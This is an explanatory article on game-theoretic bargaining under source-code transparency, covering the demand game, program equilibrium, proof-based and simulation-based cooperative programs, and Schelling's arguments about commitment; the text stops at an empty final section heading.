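# Source-code transparency in bargaining: when revealing or reading a decision procedure helps or hurts

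## Bargaining games and what it means to read a decision procedure

Source-code transparency means that the parties to a negotiation can inspect how the other side decides, as well as what it says and does. The term comes from software, where one program can read the text of another. Companies can similarly read each other's bylaws, and a government bargaining under a published statute reveals in advance what it can and cannot concede. Game theorists study transparency through small games with exact payoffs, where they can work out who gains and who loses from the inspection.

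### The ten-dollar demand game

Two players each write down a whole number of dollars from zero to ten without seeing the other's number. If the numbers add up to ten or less, each player receives the amount they wrote down. Otherwise, both receive nothing. John Nash introduced the general form of this game in the early 1950s. It reduces bargaining to one feature, which is that the players have money to share but lose it if they ask for too much between them.

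A split is efficient if it leaves no money behind, which here means the two numbers add up to exactly ten. There are eleven such splits in whole dollars, from 0–10 to 10–0.

Every one of the eleven is an equilibrium. A player's best response is the move that pays that player most, given what the other side does. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a pair of moves that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by changing only his or her own. Take the split in which Ann demands seven and Bob demands three. If Ann asks for eight instead, the total is eleven and she gets nothing; if she asks for six, she gets six. Bob is in the same position, since four would get him nothing and two would get him two. So both stay put, although Bob would much prefer five. The argument uses only the fact that the numbers add up to ten, and it therefore covers all eleven splits.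 (At 10–0 the player with nothing is merely unable to gain, because every demand pays zero against a demand of ten. For the same reason 10–10 is also an equilibrium, the only one that wastes the money.)

Now suppose both ask for six dollars. Their demands total twelve, so both get nothing. This is not an equilibrium, since either player could have had four dollars by asking for four. But each would rather the other conceded, because the one who still asks for six gets it. If both concede, they get four dollars each and two dollars go unclaimed.

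The payoffs alone do not determine which of the eleven splits the players will reach, but habit or evolution might. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) describes a version of the game in which players may demand only three, five or seven. This version has three equilibria, and in evolutionary models the even split is more likely to emerge than the uneven ones. Ann therefore has some reason to expect a stranger to demand five, but no reason to settle for five herself if she can make Bob expect her to demand seven.

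The disagreement payoff is what a player receives if the parties fail to agree. Here it is zero for both players. In a wage dispute, it would be whatever income each side has during a strike.

### The ultimatum game, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of ten dollars, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money and takes the offer as given should accept one dollar, since the alternative is zero. A proposer who expects this will offer one dollar and keep nine. However, *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) cites an experiment in which responders accepted five dollars 96% of the time, four dollars 79%, three dollars 45%, two dollars 27% and one dollar 20%. Against those responders, offering one dollar earns the proposer an average of $1.80 (20% of nine dollars), while an even split earns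 $4.80.

In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other on a single lane, and each chooses to swerve or go straight. In one common version, both get 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The best response is always the opposite of what the other driver does, so there are two equilibria without randomizing, and the drivers disagree about which is better. The demand game is very close to Chicken if the only permitted demands are 4 and 6. Demanding 6 corresponds to going straight, and demanding 4 corresponds to swerving. The one difference is that a player who demands 4 gets 4 whichever demand the other makes.

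In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Each might get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defection is the best response to either move, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would be better off if both cooperated.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection is not an equilibrium. The efficient outcomes of the demand game are all equilibria, but Ann and Bob want different ones. This difference affects what transparency could fix. A device that made promises reliable would help two prisoners a great deal, but it is much less clear that it would help Ann and Bob, since each could use it to commit to a different split.

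### Commitments and policies

A player locks in a split by making a commitment, a binding step that removes some of the player's own options. In the classic account, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Announcing that limit achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

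The bet works only if the seller knows about it. Otherwise, as Schelling remarks, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The bet can also fail if the seller finds the third party and pays them a modest sum to release the buyer.

A commitment can be a fixed demand, which stays the same whatever the other side is or does, or it can be conditional. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), give the example of a shop that advertises televisions at $500 and promises to match any competitor's price. This commitment is conditional because the price the shop will charge depends on the prices its competitors have committed to.

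The general idea behind both is a policy, a complete plan with an action for each thing one might learn. A responder in the ultimatum game could receive any of eleven offers, from zero to ten dollars, and needs a yes or no for each, which makes 2,048 possible policies. "Accept anything above zero" is one and "accept five or more" is another. A proposer who offers five dollars can't tell these two apart, but one who knows the responder's policy will offer one dollar to the first responder and five to the second.

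### Three things a negotiator can disclose

A negotiator can let the other side see what it values, what move it has made, or how it will decide.

Disclosure of values usually concerns a reservation price, the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. When both sides know both reservation prices, they know the range within which a deal is possible, but not where in that range it will fall. Schelling observed that at any price inside the range, at least one party would have been willing to concede more, and the other party knows it. The same problem arises in the demand game. Ann and Bob know everything about each other's values from the start, since each simply wants more dollars, but all eleven efficient splits are equilibria.

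Disclosing a move is much more decisive. If Bob learns that Ann has irrevocably demanded seven, he demands three and the bargaining is over. But he has learned only her demand, and too late to influence it.

A decision procedure is the rule or program that turns what an agent knows into what it does. Suppose that Ann hands her decision to such a rule. Bob reads the rule and then writes down a plain number, to which the rule responds. Three rules she might choose give very different results:

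| Ann's rule | Bob's best demand | Ann receives | Bob receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand seven, whatever Bob demands | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Demand ten minus Bob's number | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Demand five if Bob's number is five or less, otherwise demand ten | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rule "ten minus Bob's number" always makes a best response, and it is ruinous for Ann once Bob can read it. Yet if Bob wrote down five, that rule and the one below it would both answer with five, and someone who saw only the moves could not tell them apart. The rules differ in what Ann would have done if Bob had asked for more. Disclosing a procedure adds this information because it shows how its owner would respond to each move the other side could make, including moves the other side then decides not to try.

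### The program game

In the table, only Ann's side responds to anything. When both sides submit rules that respond to each other, the rules can be circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. They solve this by letting a commitment respond only to the other side's commitment as written, not to the move it produces. Each shop then advertises a posted price and a rule that applies to the competitor's posted price. Both shops post $500, subtract $50 from the other's posted price, and sell at $450.

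The program game builds this remedy into its definition. Start from an ordinary two-player game with a set of moves and a payoff function for each player, *u*₁ and *u*₂. In the demand game the moves are the whole numbers from zero to ten. The players do not choose moves directly. Each submits a program, *p*₁ or *p*₂, without having seen the other's. Each program then receives the other's code as its input and produces a move as its output:

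*a*₁ = *p*₁(*p*₂)  and  *a*₂ = *p*₂(*p*₁)

Player 1 receives *u*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂) and player 2 receives *u*₂(*a*₁, *a*₂).

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this definition, with two conditions. Every program must eventually stop and output a move, whatever code it receives. The permitted programs must also include the constant ones, which ignore their input and always make the same move, so that a fixed demand is always available. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows programs that never stop to be counted instead as having made a default move, such as defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

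A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz took this fact from John von Neumann and used it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) to define a program equilibrium, a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by changing only its own.

The definition depends very little on software. Duclaux and colleagues list model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves), company bylaws and government constitutions as things that can serve as code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, likewise treat source code as a formal model of the processes by which an institution operates. A contract also qualifies, because each party binds itself to perform on condition that the other is bound too. Schelling gives the example of a purchasing agent whose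 board has authorized $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. This agent qualifies too, provided the seller can see the authorization.

These stand-ins are not equally good. Bylaws leave room for judgment that no reader can foresee, and a file of model weights contains the whole procedure but is very hard to interpret. Duclaux and colleagues point out that in most practical settings agents have only partial transparency. One agent may be able to question the other without seeing inside it, or may know only that both come from the same family of models.

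### Being read and reading

Whether transparency pays is really two questions. One is whether it pays to be read, and the other is whether it pays to read.

The table shows that having her decision procedure read can help or hurt Ann. Her flat demand of seven earns her seven dollars because Bob knows about it. If he did not, he might well write down five, and both would get nothing. If Ann instead uses the rule that always makes a best response, she should want to keep it secret.

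Bob's ability to read Ann's rule can improve his result against every rule she might submit and still leave him worse off, because it changes which rule she submits. Once she has submitted a rule, he does at least as well knowing it as guessing, since he can always write down the number he would have written anyway. But Ann chooses her rule with Bob's abilities in mind. A flat seven is attractive to her if she expects him to read it and adjust, but foolish if she expects him to write down five regardless.

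The basic program game leaves out this choice because both programs read each other automatically. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), each agent decides separately, before bargaining begins, which commitments to make and when, and whether to open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other agent's commitments.

There are three competing views on these questions. The first, which grew out of program equilibrium, is that players who disclose conditional programs to each other can cooperate safely where they otherwise could not. The second, which has roots in Schelling's essay, is that a player who reads an opponent's commitments gives the opponent a reason to commit to a fixed demand, and may do better not to look. The third is that a player can read everything without harm if its policy is to refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable.

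## The case for mutual disclosure through conditional programs

Two players who can read each other's programs can make a promise that neither could make credibly in words. The shortest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace this program to papers by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s, and call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own copies. Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 while thinking about software agents on the internet. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to the public. Each would like to use the other's disk and keep their own private, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

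### A program that cooperates with its own copies

Under the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If Ann and Bob both submit the copy-matching program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.

If Ann submits any other program, even the same one with an extra character, the comparison in Bob's program fails and it defects. Ann then gets 2 if her new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both worse than 3. The same holds for Bob. Neither gains by changing only their own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

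In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann could defect against a cooperating Bob and collect 5. In the program game, Bob's move depends on Ann's program, so she can't assume his move will stay the same if she changes her program.

Disclosure doesn't force anyone to cooperate, though. Two programs that always defect, whatever they read, are also in equilibrium. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomizes can be reproduced in the program game if each player submits a program that always makes that player's equilibrium move.

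(The program has to compare the other text with its own, so it needs access to its own text. Tennenholtz simply gave his programming language a term for this. In an ordinary language, a programmer can get the same effect with a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code.)

### The same trick with ten dollars

To divide ten dollars, Ann and Bob can each submit the program "demand 5 if the other's code equals mine, otherwise demand 10". The codes match, so both programs demand 5 and each player receives five dollars.

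Suppose Ann submits some other program instead. Bob's program then demands ten dollars. If Ann's program demands between one and ten dollars, the total exceeds ten and she gets nothing, and if it demands zero, she also gets nothing. Switching to any other program therefore loses her five dollars.

The program created a new outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the even split was already an equilibrium of the ordinary demand game. Here the program changes what a fixed demand earns. Ann's fixed demand for seven succeeded when Bob read it and gave way, but it earns her nothing against the copy-matching program.

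Carrying out his threat costs Bob three dollars. If Ann's program demands seven unconditionally, his program demands ten and he gets nothing, when a demand of three would have earned him three dollars. This problem doesn't come up in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best response to a defector. In the demand game, the threat is credible only because Bob submits his program before seeing Ann's and cannot revise it afterward.

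### The folk theorem for program games

Tennenholtz showed that the same method works in any game, within one limit. Suppose Bob stops caring about his own payoff and tries only to keep Ann's down, while Ann responds as well as she can. What she still gets is her guaranteed payoff, which Tennenholtz calls her threat point:

*v*₁ = min over *s*₂ of [ max over *s*₁ of *u*₁(*s*₁, *s*₂) ]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the players' strategies, which may randomize among moves. Bob's guaranteed payoff *v*₂ is defined the same way with the roles exchanged. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some pair of strategies produces it, with each player randomizing independently. The theorem is that a pair of payoffs (*x*₁, *x*₂) arises in some program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and *x*₁ ≥ *v*₁ and *x*₂ ≥ *v*₂. Game theorists call such results folk theorems because an early one, about repeated games,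 circulated before anyone published it.

One half of the proof is the construction already described, in which the players write the desired strategies into a common program, along with the punishments that hold a deviator down to the threat point. The strategies can differ between players because Tennenholtz's program contains instructions for every player and checks which player it is acting for. Two identical texts can therefore demand seven for Ann and three for Bob. For the other half, suppose a pair of programs gave Ann less than *v*₁. In a two-player game, she could switch to a program that ignores Bob's code and plays the mix of moves that guarantees her at least *v*₁ whatever he does, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

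In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 2, because the worst Bob can do to Ann is defect, and she can then defect too. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than that, at 3 each, but so do some unequal arrangements. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an arrangement of this kind in a February 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. With the payoffs used here, Ann might always cooperate while Bob cooperates only 80% of the time. Ann averages 2.4 and Bob 3.4, and Ann accepts this because any other program would give her at most 2. If Bob cooperated only 60% of the time, Ann would average 1.8, and she would do better by defecting.

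In the demand game, either player can hold the other to zero by demanding all ten dollars, so neither can guarantee themselves more than zero. The theorem therefore implies that conditional programs can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs, including wasteful ones. For example, if Ann and Bob both submit "demand 4 if the other's code equals mine, otherwise demand 10", they are in equilibrium with two dollars unclaimed. In the ordinary game, this outcome would not be an equilibrium, because either player could gain by demanding six. The theorem does not determine which of the sustainable outcomes the players will choose.

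### Why exact matching is fragile

The copy-matching program only works if two people write exactly the same text. An extra space breaks it, as Oesterheld pointed out in the interview, and so does a change in wording. If one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate", the programs defect against each other even though the intention is the same. The result is worse in the demand game, where two people who would have been happy with five dollars each both demand ten and get nothing.

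Players could talk first and agree on a file. That may work for a single deal, but it is much harder when different people write programs at different times for many purposes. Players could also give the program a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues object that this only enlarges the clique, and that people would have to work out in advance which programs belong on the list.

Relaxing the comparison to look for encouraging signs in the opponent's code doesn't help either. In a tournament of such programs around 2014, Oesterheld recalled, many entrants checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. He thought the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

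Researchers have proposed two repairs, and both replace the comparison of texts with a test of what the other program will do.

### Programs that look for a proof

The obvious way to test the other program is to run it and copy its move. If both players submit programs that do this, neither program ever produces a move, because Ann's runs Bob's, which runs Ann's again, and so on forever.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the loop with a program they call FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can describe what any program does. Critch and colleagues study a version that considers only proofs up to some maximum length, and call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".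 As long as the formal system proves only true statements, neither program will cooperate with an opponent that defects.

The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets FairBot. Ann's program cooperates only if it finds a proof that Bob's will, and Bob's cooperates only if it finds a proof that Ann's will, so each proof seems to require the other first. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof and the programs would defect.

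In fact both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, a participant in the online discussions from which much of this work grew, proved it first, using a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be any statement. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable" and ⊢ for "the system proves":

if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P

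The condition is harder to meet than it looks. A consistent system cannot prove, for every statement, that a proof of it would guarantee its truth. But the condition does hold for two FairBots:

1. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose that a proof of P exists. Ann's program would then find a proof that Bob's cooperates, and Bob's would find a proof that Ann's cooperates. Given how the two programs work, both would cooperate, and P would be true.
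3. Step 2 relies only on the text of the two programs, so the formal system can carry out the same reasoning. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
5. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ, constructed to mean "if Ψ is provable, then P". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "Ψ is provable", and combining this with Ψ gives a proof of P. By assumption, if P is provable then P is true. So if Ψ is provable, P is true, which is what Ψ means. This proves Ψ, so Ψ is provable, and P follows.

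There is no infinite regress because neither program runs the other. Each searches through candidate proofs of finite length for a valid one, and there is a valid proof that covers both programs' moves.

Real programs also need a limit on how long they search for a proof. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length, and two DUPOC programs cooperate if their limits are high enough. The limits don't have to be equal, but ten characters, for example, is too few to prove even that a program which always defects will defect.

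### A self-fulfilling prophecy can go wrong

Löb's argument can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which looks friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates by default. But when two CUPOD programs with a high enough search limit meet, the reasoning above applies with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Each finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect.

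CUPOD does badly against DUPOC as well. Duclaux and colleagues proved this in 2026 with a transposition argument. Suppose DUPOC found a proof that CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout that proof would give an equally long proof that DUPOC defects. But DUPOC cooperates when it finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates, which is a contradiction. DUPOC's search must therefore fail, and CUPOD's must fail for the same reason. Each program then plays its default move, so DUPOC defects and earns 5, while CUPOD cooperates and earns nothing. Duclaux and colleagues verified their results in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

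Critch and colleagues warn that two organizations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they become transparent to each other while still following CUPOD-like policies, each may conclude that the other is about to defect and act on that conclusion. They suggest that such organizations first switch to the opposite policy, cooperating only once they know that the other side will.

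One proposal, the "cooperative affidavit", is for two organizations whose own rules already require them to cooperate once they have good reason to expect cooperation from the other. Each side inspects the other's policies, culture and staff, and both sign a document stating that, given these findings, both will cooperate. The document contains no penalties. If this works, it is because the signed findings give each side good reason to expect cooperation. It is a conjecture that Löb's theorem carries over to committees of people.

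Proof-based programs also give other players a reason to make their code readable. DUPOC defects unless it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, so an opponent that would have cooperated still meets defection if its code is too tangled for a proof of the permitted length. Critch and colleagues therefore expect DUPOC programs in a population to favor opponents whose cooperation is easy to check, though they leave the conditions for this as an open problem.

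FairBot's owner loses out when the opponent always cooperates, because FairBot cooperates too and earns 3 instead of the 5 it would get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it, but PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

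### Programs that run each other

Proofs about a program can be very hard to find, especially if the program is a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to running the opponent's program instead, and avoids the infinite loop that can occur when two programs run each other. The proposed program cooperates with some small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's move.

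Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Ann's program has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs Bob's program, which likewise has a 10% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs Ann's again. The chance that the chain is still going after *n* rounds is 0.9ⁿ, or about half a percent after 50 rounds. The chain ends with probability 1, after ten rounds on average. It always ends in cooperation, and every earlier round copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

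It remains to check that Ann can't gain by submitting something else. Say that her new program cooperates with probability *p* against Bob's. Bob's program then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. With the payoffs used here, Ann's average payoff works out to 2 + 3*q* − 2*p*, or

2 + 3ε + (1 − 3ε)*p*

If ε is less than one third, her expected payoff rises with *p*, so she does best by always cooperating, which gives her 3. Always defecting gives her 2 + 3ε, or 2.3 when ε is 0.1. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two thirds for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 and mutual defectors get 1 each.

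Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His program does something similar in a game played only once, using simulated rounds instead of real ones.

The same idea works for dividing the ten dollars. With probability ε, the program demands five. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and demands five if the opponent demands five or less, and ten if the opponent demands more. Two such programs split the money evenly, by the same reasoning as before. An opponent that demands six gets nothing, since it faces a demand of either five or ten. A simple program that always demands five gets five dollars, however it is written, whereas the copy-matching program would have left both players with nothing.

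Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other, provided that PrudentBot allows for its opponent occasionally cooperating unconditionally. Two players can therefore write such programs separately, using quite different methods, and still cooperate, whereas the copy-matching program cooperates with neither kind.

| Program | When it cooperates | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against a program that always cooperates |
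|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching (CliqueBot) | The other text is identical | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot, or DUPOC with a high limit | It finds a proof that the other cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | It finds that proof, and a proof that the other defects against a constant defector | Cooperates | Defects |
| Oesterheld's simulating program | With probability ε regardless, otherwise if the simulated opponent does | Cooperates | Cooperates |

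Simulation gets harder with three or more players. A program that simulates each of two opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those can start more. For small ε, the number of simulations can grow so quickly that the programs may never finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine which round it is in, then passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, which puts them at an earlier round. The simulations therefore eventually reach the first round and stop.

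With the shared list of random numbers, simulating programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player strictly more than their guaranteed payoff. Without it, they can't sustain some of these outcomes, as Cooper and colleagues show with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets ten. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others nothing, unless both of the others have hired a lawyer, in which case everyone gets nine. When the programs draw their random numbers separately, a pirate can submit one that defects three quarters of the time. The other two can't reliably hire their lawyers at the same time, so the defector averages more than 10.6, and the even split is not an equilibrium for the simulating programs that Cooper and colleagues propose.

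### Freaky Fairness and groups that deviate together

In 2009 Slepnev tried to extend copy-matching into a general solution for games with transferable payoffs, in which players can pass their winnings to each other afterward. He called his algorithm Freaky Fairness. He argued that if every player submitted it, together they would earn the largest possible total, and no player or group could gain by submitting anything else.

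The algorithm first computes a security value for every group of players, which is the total the group can guarantee itself whatever the others do. It then checks whether the other programs are exact copies of its own text. If they all are, it plays its part in the outcome with the highest total and divides the money according to the Shapley value. This formula pays each player the average of what he or she adds to a group, over all the orders in which the players could join. If some programs are not copies, it plays to hold their owners, as a group, down to their security value.

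This works well for Ann and Bob's ten dollars. Neither can guarantee anything alone, but together they can guarantee ten. The first to join adds zero and the second adds ten, so each has a Shapley value of five, averaged over both orders. Freaky Fairness then behaves the same as "demand 5 if the other's code equals mine, otherwise demand 10".

Slepnev's proof fails with three players because the Shapley value can give a group less than its security value. Slepnev argued that a group that deviates can win no more than its security value, because everyone else plays to hold it down, and that a group that sticks with the algorithm gets at least that much, because the Shapley value guarantees it. A reader with the username benelliott disproved the second claim in *Freaky unfairness* with a game in which each of three players nominates someone, possibly themselves, and anyone with at least two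 nominations wins $300.

Any two players can guarantee $300 by nominating one of themselves, while a single player can guarantee nothing. The players are in identical positions, so the Shapley value gives each of them $100. If two players abandon Freaky Fairness, nominate one of themselves and split the prize, they get $150 each, and the third player can't stop them.

A different sharing rule would not help. Each of the three pairs would need at least $300 to be satisfied, or $900 in total. Every player belongs to two pairs, so this total counts each dollar twice, and the players would need $450 to share but have only $300. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core, meaning that under any division, some group could do better on its own. Where the core is not empty, a version of Freaky Fairness still works, although it may have to use a division other than the Shapley value.

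Slepnev accepted the correction, and in 2011 he added a note to his post that the result was much less applicable than he had thought. The result fails only when players deviate as a group. A single player who abandons the algorithm in the $300 game gets nothing instead of $100, so the programs are still a Nash equilibrium. The result also still holds for two-person bargaining, where the only possible groups are Ann, Bob, and the two of them together. But in a negotiation among three or more parties, reading each other's code doesn't stop two of them from writing programs that exclude the third.

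### What this view claims about bargaining

According to this view, a negotiator should want the other side to read a program that accepts an agreed split and refuses anything greedier, because the opponent learns only that asking for more will fail. A negotiator who hides the program gives up this advantage and may also fail the other side's check of its code. If both sides disclose, they can sustain any division that gives each at least the payoff it could guarantee itself.

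In the demand game, conditional programs add protection against fixed demands. They protect a split that both sides have reached by other means, but they do not determine which split that is. If Ann uses her program to insist on seven and Bob uses his to insist on five, both will demand ten, and full disclosure will have gained them nothing.

All of this assumes that the disclosed code is the code that runs. Otherwise, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann could show Bob the copy-matching program, run one that always defects, and collect 5 while he gets nothing.

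The case for mutual disclosure also assumes that both sides can read each other's programs. Suppose Ann's program can read Bob's, but his cannot read hers. His program then can't compare itself with hers, simulate it or prove anything about it, so he can only submit a demand that doesn't depend on her program. If he expects her program to give way, he will demand a lot.

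## The case for not looking at an opponent's commitments

If Ann gives up her ability to read Bob's commitments, and Bob knows she has, he no longer has a reason to demand a lot. A demand of nine dollars would then probably leave him with nothing. Schelling made this argument about letters and radios, and it applies almost unchanged to programs.

### Out of reach of the other side's offer

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he came up with the idea of commitment in graduate school and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

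Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer and a seller know the range of prices that both could accept. Whoever first names a price in that range and adds those words has made a final offer. The other accepts it, because any price in the range is better than no sale.

Now suppose they bargain by letter. An offer binds its author on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign an offer of $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the mail. Both are then bound to incompatible offers, so there is no sale. Each has to consider this risk before signing.

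If the seller can send letters but not receive them, the buyer gains nothing by committing first, because the seller won't hear of it and may sign for $19,000 anyway. A buyer who understands this will see that he can prevent a stalemate only by holding back, which gives the seller the stronger position even though the seller knows less. But if the buyer believes that his letters are arriving, he may commit as usual, and both of them lose.

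Being out of reach can also protect people from threats. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom from relatives he can't contact. Schelling even suggests a law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, though he admits it may be impractical.

This defense works only if the target is unreachable before the other side commits to the threat. Being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help, because by then the threatener is bound to carry out the threat. Someone who can't hide may be able to commit first instead. In Schelling's example, a police officer with numbered tickets that can't be erased writes down the license number before speaking to the driver, who then has nothing to gain from a threat.

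### The parachutist with half a radio

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagines two people who parachute into unfamiliar country and have to find each other quickly to be rescued. Both have maps, and neither likes walking. With two working radios, they could argue about where to meet. Suppose instead that one of them announces his position, adds that his transmitter works but his receiver doesn't, and says he will wait where he is. The other has to walk the whole way, because the first can't hear a counteroffer.

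Schelling tried a similar puzzle on an informal sample. One parachutist knew where the second had landed, the second did not know where the first was, and each knew what the other knew. Most people in the uninformed role chose to stay where they were, and nearly all of those in the informed role chose to walk to them.

The parachutists' main aim is to meet, so the informed one has little temptation to refuse. Money is easier to fight over, but when Schelling had 40 people play the demand game for $100 without communicating, 36 asked for exactly $50, and two others asked for $49 and $49.99. Against these 40 people, a demand of $50 would have succeeded at least 38 times and earned at least $47.50 on average. A demand of $90 could have succeeded at most twice, for an average of no more than $4.50. When players can't read each other, a greedy demand is likely to earn very little, at least if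 most people expect an even split.

### A program that gives way to "return 9"

Reading an opponent's code can force a negotiator to accept a worse deal. Slepnev showed this with a program that reads its opponent's code and then makes whatever demand will get it the most. When two copies of the program divide a total of ten, each demands five. But against the one-line program "return 9", the most it can get is one, so it demands one.

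If Ann submits such a program, Bob gets five dollars by submitting a copy of it and nine by submitting "return 9", so two copies are not a program equilibrium. The copy-matching program avoids this because it never yields to a fixed demand. Ann's program is better at getting money out of whatever program it faces, and that is why Bob gains by replacing his own reasoning program with a fixed demand.

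The developer of the algorithm that Slepnev was criticizing wasn't entirely convinced. Suppose Ann finds a rock with "take 9" written on it, and nobody put it there with her in mind. Taking the remaining dollar is then sensible. Her habit of doing so becomes a problem if it gives someone a motive to leave such rocks where she will find them.

### How the better predictor loses

Slepnev described a starker version in 2011, and Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein retold it in 2015. The user Gram_Stone quotes their account in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. A human plays the ten-dollar demand game against an agent that can simulate him completely. The agent follows updateless decision theory, meaning it tries to act on the policy that looked best before it learned anything. The human doesn't really understand how the agent works but has heard that it is a very powerful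 predictor. He reasons that if he writes nine, the agent will foresee it and write one, so he writes nine and the agent writes one.

One is the agent's best response to a nine. The human's choice takes very little knowledge. He only has to know that the agent will predict him correctly and then make its best response. Against such an agent he receives whatever he writes, up to nine, so he writes nine. (If he wrote ten, the agent would have no reason to leave him the money.)

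The agent can't use the same reasoning on the human. It could resolve to write five whatever the human does, but the human can't simulate it and would never find out. Only the agent can see the other player's number, so only its choice depends on the other's, and the human in effect chooses both numbers. A commenter on Gram_Stone's post observed that the result would be the same if one player showed his number and left the room before the other had written anything.

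A high demand can be the better choice even if the opponent predicts it imperfectly. Gram_Stone considers a version with three dollars in which each player demands either one or two. Demanding one always pays one dollar. Demanding two pays two dollars if the opponent foresees it and demands one, and otherwise pays nothing, so it is better when the opponent predicts correctly more than half the time. With ten dollars, demanding nine beats a safe five if the opponent foresees it more than 5/9 of the time (about 56%).

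Some commenters questioned whether the agent had lost at all, since it came out a dollar ahead. In that sense, a rock on a gas pedal also "wins" at Chicken, although it has no preferences to satisfy. Their point is fair for the final move, because no other number would have paid the agent more. But the agent does worse than one that can't predict, if the human would have asked that one for only five dollars.

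### The stupid winner

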